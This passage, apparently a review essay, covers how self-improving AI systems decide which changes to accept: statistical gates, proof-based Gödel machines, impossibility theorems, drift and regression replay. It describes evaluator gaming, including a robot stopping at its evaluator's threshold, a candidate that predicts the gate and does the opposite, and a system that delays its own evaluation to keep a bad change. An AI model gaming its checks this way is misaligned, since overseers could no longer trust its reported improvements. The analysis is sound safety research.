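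The remedy is a bigger test set, but detecting small gains takes a very large one. By Sun and colleagues' approximate formula, reliably detecting a true gain of one percentage point in the first round takes about 12,700 tasks if the two versions of the coding agent get different results on one task in eight. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 tasks.

Sun and colleagues compared gates on a single classification problem. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. They repeated every run 30 times and estimated the true effect of each accepted change on 50,000 held-out examples. The table gives the results for a test set of 2,000 examples.

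| Gate | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate that beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Archive in the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Split a 5% budget equally over all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

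REUSE made no false acceptances and the simplest gate made 75, yet both ended with the same gain, so false acceptances did little harm to performance in this experiment. They would matter more if every change also made the system slower or harder to understand, or if someone needed to rely on the record of improvements.

The equal split also had no false acceptances, although it doesn't protect against a proposer that adapts to the test set. The experiment therefore supports careful budgeting but doesn't show that this protection was necessary. REUSE probably gained more than the equal split because it uses much more of its budget in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find. Sun and colleagues haven't yet tried REUSE on coding agents.

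Other researchers consider it too strict to limit the chance of even one false acceptance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) proposes limiting the expected share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. At a limit of 5%, about two of forty accepted changes could be harmful. That may be tolerable if the loss is a drop in the number of repaired bugs, which later changes can make up, but not if the agent breaks a rule it must never break.

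These guarantees cover only the quantity the gate measures, so none of them rules out a search tool that reads other people's files. REUSE also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the work that matters.

### How often researchers run these checks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined how often published work uses such controls. They searched titles and abstracts on a preprint server for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, up to 17 October 2026, and found 173 records. Of these, 114 described a working loop and an experiment on it, and 90 of those called their own system recursively self-improving.

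An AI assistant read each paper in full and proposed codes for 30 features. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 papers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng used the disagreements to clarify their rules, and recoded the affected features in all the papers. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements in the sample, siding with the human coder in 174. One paper later dropped out of the sample, leaving 29, of which seven mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation.

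| Reported practice | 90 self-described systems | 29 human-checked papers |
|---|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 81 (90%) | 83% |
| Tests that played no part in selection | 54 (60%) | 41% |
| A null control | 17 (19%) | 28% |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 (19%) | 14% |
| At least two reruns of the whole loop, with separate evaluation | 20 (22%) | 14% |

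A null control runs the loop with shuffled feedback or useless proposals to measure how much apparent gain comes from selection alone. The human-checked figures are more reliable, but they cover only 29 papers, so the true share with properly separate tests could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 59%. The census also covers only what papers report, so a missing control doesn't mean that the loop failed to improve anything.

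Some of the papers show what the missing controls would catch. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. If the first scores had not been inflated, only about half would have been higher. Another loop raised a coding agent's score from 50.8% to 93.2% on its 60 development tasks, but the agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

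Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics project in which separate tests were not enough. The loop accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted a reach as successful once the robot came within a certain distance of the object, and it learned to stop exactly at that distance. More trials or a stricter error budget would only have confirmed that the robot could reliably stop at that distance.

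Researchers who claim that a system has become better at improving itself must also compare the earlier and later meta agents on the same starting program with the same budget. Otherwise, the later agent may achieve more simply because its program is easier to improve. Of the 26 self-described self-improving systems with such a claim, only four came with this comparison.

*Hyperagents* did not pass this check in the audit. In its transfer experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs to develop graders for maths olympiad solutions. The score rose from 0.0 to 0.630 in 50 iterations with the meta agent frozen. But the task agent had moved to the new problem along with the meta agent, so either could have caused the rise.

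The November 2026 version of the paper tests the two agents separately. Moving only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, moving only the task agent gave 0.100, and moving neither gave no gain. This is good evidence that the meta agent had become better at improving programs. Some of the gain may again come from learning the required answer format, which the starting agent got wrong.

### Accepting a change provisionally

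Bas Steunebrink, one of Holon's designers, took a different approach in an earlier paper with Thórisson and Schmidhuber, *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016). They complain that research usually starts with an agent and a ready-made modification, then asks whether the agent can prove the modification beneficial and safe. This leaves out how the agent finds a modification and how anyone builds an agent that can evaluate one. They propose experience-based AI instead, in which changes are small and must be shown to work in use.

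Steunebrink gave his reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. Designers can't describe a complex environment exactly or foresee where the agent will end up, so a proof about a controlled environment may not apply when something unexpected happens. Steunebrink's slides (2017) list five properties that self-modifications should have. The explanations below use AERA as an example, since its design fits the list well.

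- **Fine-grained:** each change is small, so its results reflect on that change alone. In AERA, a change can be a single causal model.
- **Additive:** the system adds new knowledge beside the old and doesn't overwrite it.
- **Tentative:** a new piece starts with little influence, as AERA's scoring formula ensures.
- **Rated over time:** the rating changes as experience accumulates.
- **Revertible:** the system can take a piece out of use if its rating falls.

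Such a system judges a change by how well the change has worked so far, so it doesn't need a benchmark or a proof before each one. Steunebrink calls this evidence "backward-looking". Two advantages are that the ratings come from the system's actual work and that the proposer has no fixed set of test tasks to learn.

Chance still affects the ratings. If AERA creates 100 useless models that are right half the time, about three of them will have a perfect record after five predictions, and a score of 0.83. Their scores will fall with further use, but the system may act on their predictions before then. Ratings can also be slow to reflect changes in the world. A model with 20 correct predictions out of 20 scores 0.95, and if it then fails 20 times in a row, it still scores 0.49.

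A provisional gate also makes it harder to tell whether a change caused an improvement. If the coding agent repairs more bugs in the month after it adopts a new tool, the bugs may have been easier. A benchmark gate avoids this problem by giving both versions the same tasks. A provisional gate could avoid it too by running the old version alongside the new one for a while, at roughly twice the cost.

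Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber want to control growth mainly through education, by choosing the experiences the system learns from. The teachers then need to know what it has understood. The 2016 paper works towards a "test theory" for gauging how well an agent understands the material. In his slides, Steunebrink proposes many "pressure tests" over time, especially of the agent's understanding of ethical constraints.

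An easy test of the coding agent's rule against reading other projects would give it a bug it can fix without breaking the rule. A pressure test might give it little time and a bug whose quickest fix is in another project's files. An agent that passes the easy test may have had no reason to break the rule. Keeping the rule through many varied pressure tests is better evidence that it will keep it in a new situation. The results are still only a sample, and the teachers have to think of the relevant kinds of pressure to test.

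### When reverting comes too late

Undoing a bad change restores the system's own code, but it may not reverse everything the change caused before its rating arrived. Suppose the coding agent adopts the search tool that indexes the whole disk, and its owners discover this after a week. They can restore the old tool in seconds, but the agent has already read other people's files, and the owners can't recall anything it copied from them into its answers. The agent may also have used the tool to write other changes, which can keep causing damage after the tool is removed.

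Rare harm is a particular problem for ratings. If a tool works 999 times and deletes a customer's database once, AERA's formula gives it a score of 0.998. The rating would have to weight failures by the harm they cause. Even with that weighting, the system would learn about the danger only after a deletion. To be 95% confident that such an accident happens less than once in 1,000 uses, the owners would need to see about 3,000 uses without one.

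Isolation reduces the risk. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, with time limits and restricted network access. They recorded every code change so they could roll it back, and did not use the resulting agents for real development work. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate that runs the current version and the candidate on the same tasks in isolated working copies, and rejects the candidate when the result is unclear. Sengupta notes that a change can alter the conditions under which the gate tests it, and does not claim to have proved the whole arrangement safe.

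A sandbox may differ from the real environment, which is the limitation that led Steunebrink to turn to experience, so combining the two approaches seems sensible. The owners can test a change in isolation first, then let the agent use it on real work where every action can be undone, and widen its permissions as its record grows. Experience comes too late to guard against actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. For those, the owners need a check beforehand, such as a person's approval or a rule that blocks the action.

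## What an automatic check can guarantee

When nobody can undo a change or its effects, the owners of a self-improving system need a gate that never accepts a harmful one. They also want it to accept the useful ones, because otherwise the system stops improving. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate can do both. They call a gate sound if every change it accepts is a real improvement, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. If J(p) is the true score of version p, and V(p, q) = 1 means that the gate lets version q replace p, then:

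sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p)

complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1

Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. REUSE, the gate with the strict error budget, is close to sound on the kind of tasks it samples but far from complete.

Both definitions assume that the owners can rank any two versions by a single true score. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, objects that every change to a general-purpose system improves it in one area and worsens it in another. For example, one version may be better at chess and another at poker. The owners have to decide how to weigh such gains and losses before it makes sense to ask whether a gate is sound.

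### A gate that demands proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a gate that gets its soundness from mathematical proof. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function. The utility function is the formula for what the machine should maximise, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine changes itself as follows:

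1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the available time.
2. One of these programs also writes a candidate rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine's software, including the searcher.
3. The machine checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem". This theorem states that expected utility is higher if the machine runs the rewrite now than if it leaves its software alone.
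4. If the proof does end this way, the machine runs the rewrite.

If the machine leaves its software alone, it can still find a better rewrite later, so a proof of the target theorem also shows that waiting for one isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls the accepted change globally optimal in this sense. He gives a similar answer to the worry that a harmless first change might lead to destructive ones. Later damage would lower the expected utility of the first change, so the machine could not prove that change useful. The machine may replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one.

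Some of these proofs could be fairly easy. The machine only has to show which of two options has higher utility, without calculating the exact values. For example, it might prove that doubling the speed of part of its searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the new code.

The gate is sound in the real world only if its axioms about the world are true. Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict each other, but consistent axioms can still be false. For example, if they include the false claim that no other program uses the disk, the machine might prove that wiping the disk to free up space is an improvement.

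Such a gate can't be complete. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, whether because no proof exists or because it lacks the time or memory to find one. He adds that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either. This seems too hasty, because engineers often accept changes on weaker evidence, such as the test results that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on.

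Moser and colleagues show that, for the kind of score they study, a sound gate based on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. With unlimited time, a program could list every change such a gate will ever accept by working through all possible proofs. But no program can list all the real improvements, because it would have to identify the old versions that never produce the right answer, and a version that is still running might yet produce it. If the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, a program could add them to the gate's list and produce the complete list, which is impossible.

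### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

A system that relies on proofs must also decide whether to trust its successors' proofs. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The original agent seeks assurance that its descendants will keep to its goals.

Suppose agent A takes only actions that it can prove safe from a set of axioms. It is considering building agent B, which will follow the same rule with the same axioms. A can't check B's actions one by one in advance, because B's purpose is to find actions that A hasn't found. A therefore needs the general principle that any action the axioms prove safe is safe.

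Löb's theorem prevents A from proving this principle. Under the theorem, any set of axioms that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" already proves S. A can therefore prove the principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that action safe. If the axioms proved the principle for every statement, they would prove every statement, including false ones. Yampolskiy counts this among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, since a system needs some principle like this to verify that its modified versions still pursue the original goal.

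Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle. A could give B weaker axioms that A can prove sound, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

Not every rewrite runs into the obstacle. If a Gödel machine only speeds up a subroutine, it may be able to prove that the new version does the same things faster, without any general claim that its proofs are reliable. The difficulty is greater when a successor will make new decisions, because proofs that cover all later self-changes are probably harder to find than Schmidhuber suggests in his answer about destructive changes.

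Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can judge its successor's reasoning very probably right without having to prove that it always is. Armstrong didn't show that these agents would keep their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents give up certainty, though, so they could still build a harmful successor.

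### A candidate that does the opposite

The Gödel machine is sound but incomplete. Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete if it has to judge every possible program.

They treat each version of a system as a program. A program's true score is 1 if, given the input 0, it stops and outputs 1, however long that takes. Otherwise its score is 0. The gate is also a program, and it must always stop and answer yes or no.

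Suppose the current version, p, outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate, q, contains a copy of the gate and does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the question of whether q should replace p.
2. If the answer is yes, it outputs 0.
3. If the answer is no, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. Since the gate must either accept or reject q, it is either unsound or incomplete.

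A program like q can include a question about its own code. Many short programs print their own complete code, and a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can always be built to use its own text.

A coding agent of this kind would carry a copy of its owners' acceptance procedure, use it to predict whether they would install the agent, and repair bugs only if they wouldn't. Nobody would want to write such an agent, but a procedure that is sound and complete for all programs would have to judge it correctly, which is impossible.

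The argument also works for any other true score that depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written, as long as some programs can score better than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. They claim no new mathematical techniques, but they add a concrete candidate that defeats the gate and an analysis of how a designer might try to escape the result. They also wrote out their three main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

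### Searching, randomising and hiding the gate

A designer might require only that the gate search a list of proposals and return one improvement whenever the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues show that this searcher fails even when it can read the code of the program that generates the list. The first proposal on their list runs the searcher and checks which proposal it returns. This first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher returns it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current version.

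If the searcher picks the first proposal, the program it picked is not an improvement. If it picks another, it gets a copy of the current version, which is not an improvement either. If it returns nothing, it misses the first proposal, which would have been an improvement.

Randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time on any candidate. Because the gate always stops, it can toss only a limited number of coins for each candidate. An ordinary program could run through every possible sequence of tosses and choose the more probable answer, which would always be right. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

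Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to build the candidate that defeats the gate. That candidate still exists, so the gate is still not sound and complete for all programs. Moser and colleagues describe hiding as a defence against a particular attacker. This defence also tends to weaken with use, because each acceptance or rejection gives the proposer some information about the gate.

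Changing the gate between rounds fails for a similar reason. For every state the gate can be in, some candidate defeats it. Dividing the work between several automatic reviewers does not help either, since a single program could simulate all of them and the messages they exchange.

### What a time limit restores

These proofs allow a program to run with no time limit. Real gates limit how long a test runs and how many candidates they consider. Moser and colleagues show that a search under such limits can be sound and complete, but only for what it measures.

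Suppose the gate considers the first twenty proposals, allows ten minutes for each test, and limits how long the proposer may take to produce each proposal. The gate tests the current version, then the proposals in order, and returns the first that scores higher. If none does, it keeps the current version. This search always ends. Any proposal it returns has beaten the current version within ten minutes. If at least one of the twenty can do so, the search will find one, provided the proposer produces them all in time.

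The candidate that does the opposite is no longer a threat. To find out what the gate will decide, it would have to run the whole search itself, which means running up to twenty programs for ten minutes each. It can't finish that within its own ten minutes, so it scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

If a test has an agent act on an environment, the numbers of steps, actions and observations must also be finite, each step needs its own time limit, and the probabilities and rewards must be exact fractions. If the probabilities and rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, a program may be unable to determine whether two very close scores are equal. The gate can still be sound if it accepts only candidates that lead by a known margin, but it will reject smaller improvements.

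These limits restore a guarantee only about the proxy score, which here means success within ten minutes. The owners may also care about bugs that take an hour to repair.

### Three accepted updates that halve the true score

Moser and colleagues construct a small example to show how far the two scores can diverge. The coding agent has six bugs to repair, and the gate allows ten minutes for each. In the table, "fast" means the agent repairs the bug within ten minutes, "slow" means it takes eleven, and "fails" means it never repairs it. The measured score counts only the fast repairs, while the true score counts both fast and slow ones.

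| Version | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Bug 4 | Bug 5 | Bug 6 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | fast | slow | slow | slow | slow | fails | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | fast | fast | slow | slow | fails | fails | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | fast | fast | fast | fails | fails | fails | 3 | 3 |

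Each update makes one repair faster and loses another. The lost repair was already too slow to count toward the measured score, so that score rises by one and the gate accepts the update. After three updates, the measured score rises from 0 to 3 and the true score falls from 6 to 3. With 2k bugs, k such updates take the measured score from 0 to k and the true score from 2k to k.

Most of the stricter gates described earlier would not prevent this. Once the agent can repair a bug within ten minutes, it keeps that ability, so even a gate that rejected every measured regression would accept all three updates. Repeating the tests wouldn't help either, because the results are not random.

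A later test with a twelve-minute limit does expose the loss. Under that limit, the starting version repairs six bugs and the latest version repairs three. The owners have to test both versions, because the latest one repairs three bugs under either limit and its result alone would not reveal the loss.

Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit in each round for speed and occasionally testing with a longer one. The longer test reveals losses only on tasks that finish within its limit. If the slow repairs had taken an hour, the twelve-minute test would have missed them too. A proposer might also adapt to the schedule of longer tests, and it is not known how fast drift could then grow.

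The construction proves that this kind of drift is possible, but not how common it is. It's also rather extreme, since the starting version can repair every bug yet scores zero. Owners who saw that result would probably raise the time limit. But a milder version seems quite plausible. Suppose an agent starts trying a quick standard fix and then stopping. It now repairs more of the simple bugs in time, but no longer repairs the ones that need an hour of analysis. Since the test gives no credit for slow repairs, nothing in the loop prevents this loss.

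Yampolskiy has a related worry about bugs that don't affect performance. Because these bugs are hard to detect, they may accumulate over many generations until they interfere with the system's work or its evaluation of new versions. He compares them to mutations in living things but has no measurements of how fast they would accumulate.

The same can happen with safety rules. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a gate shows only that a change complied with the controls in place at that step, and those controls may not cover everything the owners require. They describe how an observation can gradually turn into an instruction, then a workflow rule, and finally permission to use a tool. The coding agent might note that an owner once let it skip a slow test, later save the note as general advice, and eventually turn the advice into a script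 that skips slow tests in every project. A gate that checked each step separately might approve every one.

### How much the theorems rule out

The impossibility theorems are worst-case results. They show that every automatic gate fails on at least one candidate, but not how often a gate fails on the candidates that real proposers produce, so they do not rule out a gate that rarely fails in practice.

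Moser and colleagues regard the candidate that does the opposite as the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, in which a proposer satisfies the evaluator without doing what the owners want. Real cases can be simpler. The robot that learned to stop exactly at its evaluator's threshold distance contained no copy of the evaluator. The six-bug example is closer to such cases because it involves no adversary and no program that reasons about the gate, so it seems the more useful warning for people who build these loops.

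Schmidhuber had already replied to a similar objection based on Rice's theorem. He argued that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime, so the infinite range of cases in such theorems is irrelevant to it. This is a fair reply to the mathematical objection. If the true score counts only the bugs that an agent will repair in the next year, a gate could in principle run the agent for a year and count them, but the result would come a year late. Schmidhuber observed that fully testing a single behaviour can use up a learning machine's entire life, and he wanted proofs partly because they can be much quicker than such tests.

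The theorems also concern only what programs do, so a gate can still easily check, soundly and completely, whether a protected file is identical to the original. An operating system can block an agent from reading files outside its project without predicting whether it will try. Some invariants and access limits are therefore much easier to guarantee than improvement, as long as the agent can't rewrite the functions they depend on. Designers can also restrict which changes the agent can make. If it may only choose among twenty settings for its search tool, each with a known effect on the score, the gate doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs.

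The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since they cover only programs that always stop with an answer. Moser and colleagues take this limit as a reason to base some decisions on judgements from outside the loop, but it isn't evidence that people judge well. A tired reviewer with fifty changes to read may accept bad ones and reject good ones.

Thórisson wanted the system itself to verify its growth, so his verifier would accept or reject changes automatically. No such verifier can accept every improvement and reject every other change if the programs are unrestricted. An automatic verifier could still check narrower claims, for example that a file is unchanged or that a version passed a particular test within ten minutes.

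### Isolation and unchanging safety

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a different impossibility claim: a group of language-model agents that learn from their own output can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and safety that stays the same.

In their model, the agents generate N texts in each round, may filter them by their own standards, and then train on them so that similar texts become more likely. Wang and colleagues define safety by comparison with an ideal distribution π*, which gives each possible text z the probability it would have under human standards. If P(z) is the probability that the agents now produce z, the distance from the ideal is:

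D = Σ π*(z) log [π*(z) / P(z)]

The sum runs over all possible texts. D is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the agents rarely produce texts that are common in the ideal distribution. Isolation means that each new state of the system depends on human standards only through the previous state.

Because the system is isolated, it can't gain information about human standards after the start. It could still keep all the information it has, so this step doesn't show that safety declines. To show that it does, Wang and colleagues turn to rare behaviour. If a certain safe response makes up one in 1,000 of the agents' texts, and each round of training uses 1,000 texts, the response will be missing from about 37% of rounds (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). They assume that when a behaviour and everything similar to it are missing from the training data, the behaviour's probability is expected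 to shrink.

Wang and colleagues conclude that rare safe behaviours face "decay pressure", and that isolated systems "typically" move away from the ideal once training concentrates on a narrow range of texts. Their abstract makes a much stronger claim, that the combination is impossible. The argument also covers only the rounds in which a behaviour is missing. In other rounds the behaviour may turn up more often than expected and become more likely, and they don't weigh these gains against the losses. Their concern is still reasonable, because a behaviour that disappears by chance may never come back.

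The measure also counts a loss of variety as a loss of safety. An agent that answered every request with the same refusal would never produce harmful text, but its distance from the ideal would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every other acceptable answer. The argument therefore shows only that isolated agents tend to become either more dangerous or less varied.

A system with a fixed safety filter built in from the start can also satisfy the isolation condition, since the filter brings in no new information about human standards. If the filter was good and the agents couldn't alter it, it could keep harmful texts out of the training data indefinitely. Wang and colleagues include a rule-based filter, used as an external verifier, among their remedies. They note that it can't handle new kinds of risk that its rules don't cover. This limitation is a better argument for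 outside correction than the theorem is.

Wang and colleagues ran two isolated systems for 20 rounds, both built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One trained its agents on questions they generated for each other, and the other stored lessons from its agents' conversations in a memory. After each round, they attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests, disguised to get past their safeguards, and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions. Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. The harmfulness of the retrained agents' answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The memory-based system lost its resistance to attacks more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply.

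The decline fits the theory, but the attacks already worked well on the original model, which scored 3.6. The experiment also had no comparison system that received outside corrections, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues add examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. These are anecdotes from a platform described in the paper's abstract as open-ended, so they are weak evidence about isolated systems.

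Besides the external verifier, Wang and colleagues propose comparing the agents with the original model every few rounds and rolling back to a safe version when the difference exceeds a threshold. They haven't tested these remedies. Since nobody can write down the ideal distribution or draw samples from it, developers would have to measure drift against a stored earlier version.

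## Comparing a system with its earlier versions

Suppose each update reduces the coding agent's ability to repair crashes by 1% relative to the previous version. After fifty updates, the agent has 60.5% of its original ability (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Like the slowdown that built up over forty changes, this loss doesn't show up in comparisons between neighbouring versions, so whether the owners find it depends on which version they use as the baseline.

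### Which version to compare with

The previous version is the natural baseline for judging one change, because little else differs between the two. It is a poor baseline for detecting drift, partly because chance can hide small losses. If the first version of an agent repairs 120 of 200 crashes, an update that causes a 1% loss leaves about 119. When the results of two versions are independent, chance typically shifts the difference between their counts by about ten, so nobody would notice a loss of one. After fifty such updates the agent repairs about 73, and chance can hardly explain a gap of 47. A single comparison across a long interval can therefore reveal a loss that fifty comparisons of consecutive versions would miss.

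The first version is a better baseline for this purpose, but it becomes too easy to beat as the system improves. An agent that rises from 112 repairs to 160 and then falls to 125 still beats its first version, although it has lost most of what it gained. Comparing it with its best earlier version would reveal the loss. However, the highest of many scores is usually a lucky one, so an equally good successor tends to look like a regression. The owners can correct for this by retesting the top-scoring version on new tasks before they use it as the baseline.

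Owners can apply a fixed standard, such as repairing 100 bugs from a particular set of 200, without keeping an old version running. However, the system must not be able to choose the tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) puts the evaluation tasks outside the control of the component that picks the agent's practice goals, because that component could otherwise raise the score by picking easier tasks.

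The specification often determines which baseline to use. If it limits how much the agent may slow down relative to the original, the baseline is the first version. If it requires at least 100 repairs, that number is itself a fixed standard. If it requires the agent to keep every skill it gains, the baseline is the best earlier result on each skill.

To compare versions directly, the owners must also keep the old one runnable, along with the language model and tools it used. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the January and June agents will differ in both model and scaffold. Running January's scaffold with June's model would separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new scaffold.

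When a long comparison reveals a loss, the owners need to find its source. If a single update caused most of the loss, they can find it by testing the version halfway along, then the version halfway through the half that contains the drop, and so on. With fifty updates this takes about six tests. The method doesn't help much when fifty updates each caused a 1% loss, because there is no single large drop to find.

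### Keeping a change only while reward speeds up

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, describe a way to compare a system with its own past without any test set. Their learner collects reward as it works. Before it changes itself, it records the time, its total reward so far, and whatever it needs to undo the change. From time to time, it then runs the success-story algorithm:

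1. Calculate the reward per unit of time since the latest surviving change.
2. Calculate the same rate since the surviving change before that, or since the start if there isn't one.
3. If the first rate is higher, keep all the surviving changes. Otherwise undo the latest one and return to step 1.

If R(t) is the total reward at time t, and the last two surviving changes happened at t″ and then t′, the learner keeps the later change only if:

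(R(t) − R(t′)) / (t − t′) > (R(t) − R(t″)) / (t − t″)

Take a learner with a total reward of 50 at time 100. It changed itself at time 40, when its total was 10, and again at time 80, when its total was 38.

| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The change at time 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| The change at time 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.60 |

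The algorithm undoes the second change because the rate since then is 0.60, lower than the 0.67 since the first change. It keeps the first change because 0.67 is higher than 0.50, the rate over the learner's whole life. If the algorithm had compared the rate since the second change only with the whole-life rate, it would have kept that change too. But between times 40 and 80 the learner had earned 28, a rate of 0.70, so its rate fell after the second change.

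After each run of the algorithm, the reward rate measured from each surviving change to the present is higher than the rate measured from the previous surviving change to the present. The algorithm can still remove any change if reward slows later. A change also gets credit for everything that follows it, including later improvements it made possible. An ordinary gate gives no such credit because it accepts or rejects a change before those improvements exist.

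Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated agent that had to find more and more goals in a maze. The agent searched for short programs that led to a goal, and after each success it made the instructions in the winning program more likely in future searches. With each method at its best learning rate, the agent took about 1.82 million steps over the whole sequence without the algorithm and 873,000 with it. The algorithm kept only about 6% of the changes, or about 16% in a variant that reset the agent whenever the set of goals grew.

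Most of the discarded changes had helped with an earlier goal. After the agent found the fifth goal, for example, it favoured the shortest solution to that goal so strongly that its search for the sixth went slowly. Its rate of reward fell, and the algorithm undid changes until other kinds of program became likely again. A gate that tested each change only once, on the goal that prompted it, would have kept these changes.

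The method's main weakness is that it has only one history to learn from. If the coding agent's owners bring it easier bugs in July, a useless change from June gets credit for the better results. If the bugs get harder, the algorithm undoes good changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that the method makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

In another of their experiments, the learner could decide how many rewards to wait for before the next evaluation. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as a strength, because the learner can extend an evaluation until its reward statistics are reliable. That makes sense for a system that only has to learn, but it's a problem for owners who want to verify that the system conforms to a specification, because a system that chooses when it is evaluated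 can keep a bad change for a while by delaying the evaluation. The algorithm also measures only reward, so it too would miss a search tool that reads other people's files.

### Replaying old cases

A more direct way to check for losses is to save old tasks and rerun them after each change, as programmers do with regression tests. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to agents that write their own operating rules. When an agent's scores stall or drop during a task, the agent looks at what went wrong and proposes a rule to prevent it. A program outside the agent decides whether to keep the rule.

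To decide whether to accept a rule, the program replays up to three stored failures and up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions in which some of the agent's scores were good. All scores run from 0 to 1. The program accepts the rule if the score it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more on any replayed case. Each replay uses all the rules accepted so far, and the program compares the result with the session's original score. Small losses on a case therefore add up across rules until they reach the 0.05 limit. They wouldn't add up if the program compared each version with the previous one.

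Across 16 runs with four language models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program accepted 1,244. When replay wasn't possible, the program used a weaker test that only counted how often the original failure recurred in the next three sessions. The program rejected 383 rules based on replay. In 211 of these cases (55%), the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that had worked before, so a test of the original failure alone would have accepted all 211.

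The true number of harmful rules could be higher, since two protected cases cover very little of what an agent can do. It could also be lower, because agents behave somewhat randomly and Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure whether repeated replays give the same verdict. Either way, the result is a good reason to test old successes as well as new fixes.

A separate regression guard replays the whole collection of stored cases with the current rules in force. It fails if any case loses 0.05 or more on any score, even if other cases improve. Tayebati and colleagues state three limits:

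- The guard covers only the properties that the scores measure, which in this study are about task performance and not about safety.
- It detects only regressions that the stored cases bring out.
- It is only as reliable as the evaluator that scores the replays.

The last problem had already appeared during development, when the language models serving as judges marked agents down for using the harness's own read-only tools. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% cited these harmless calls as faults. Revised instructions reduced this to 0.17%.

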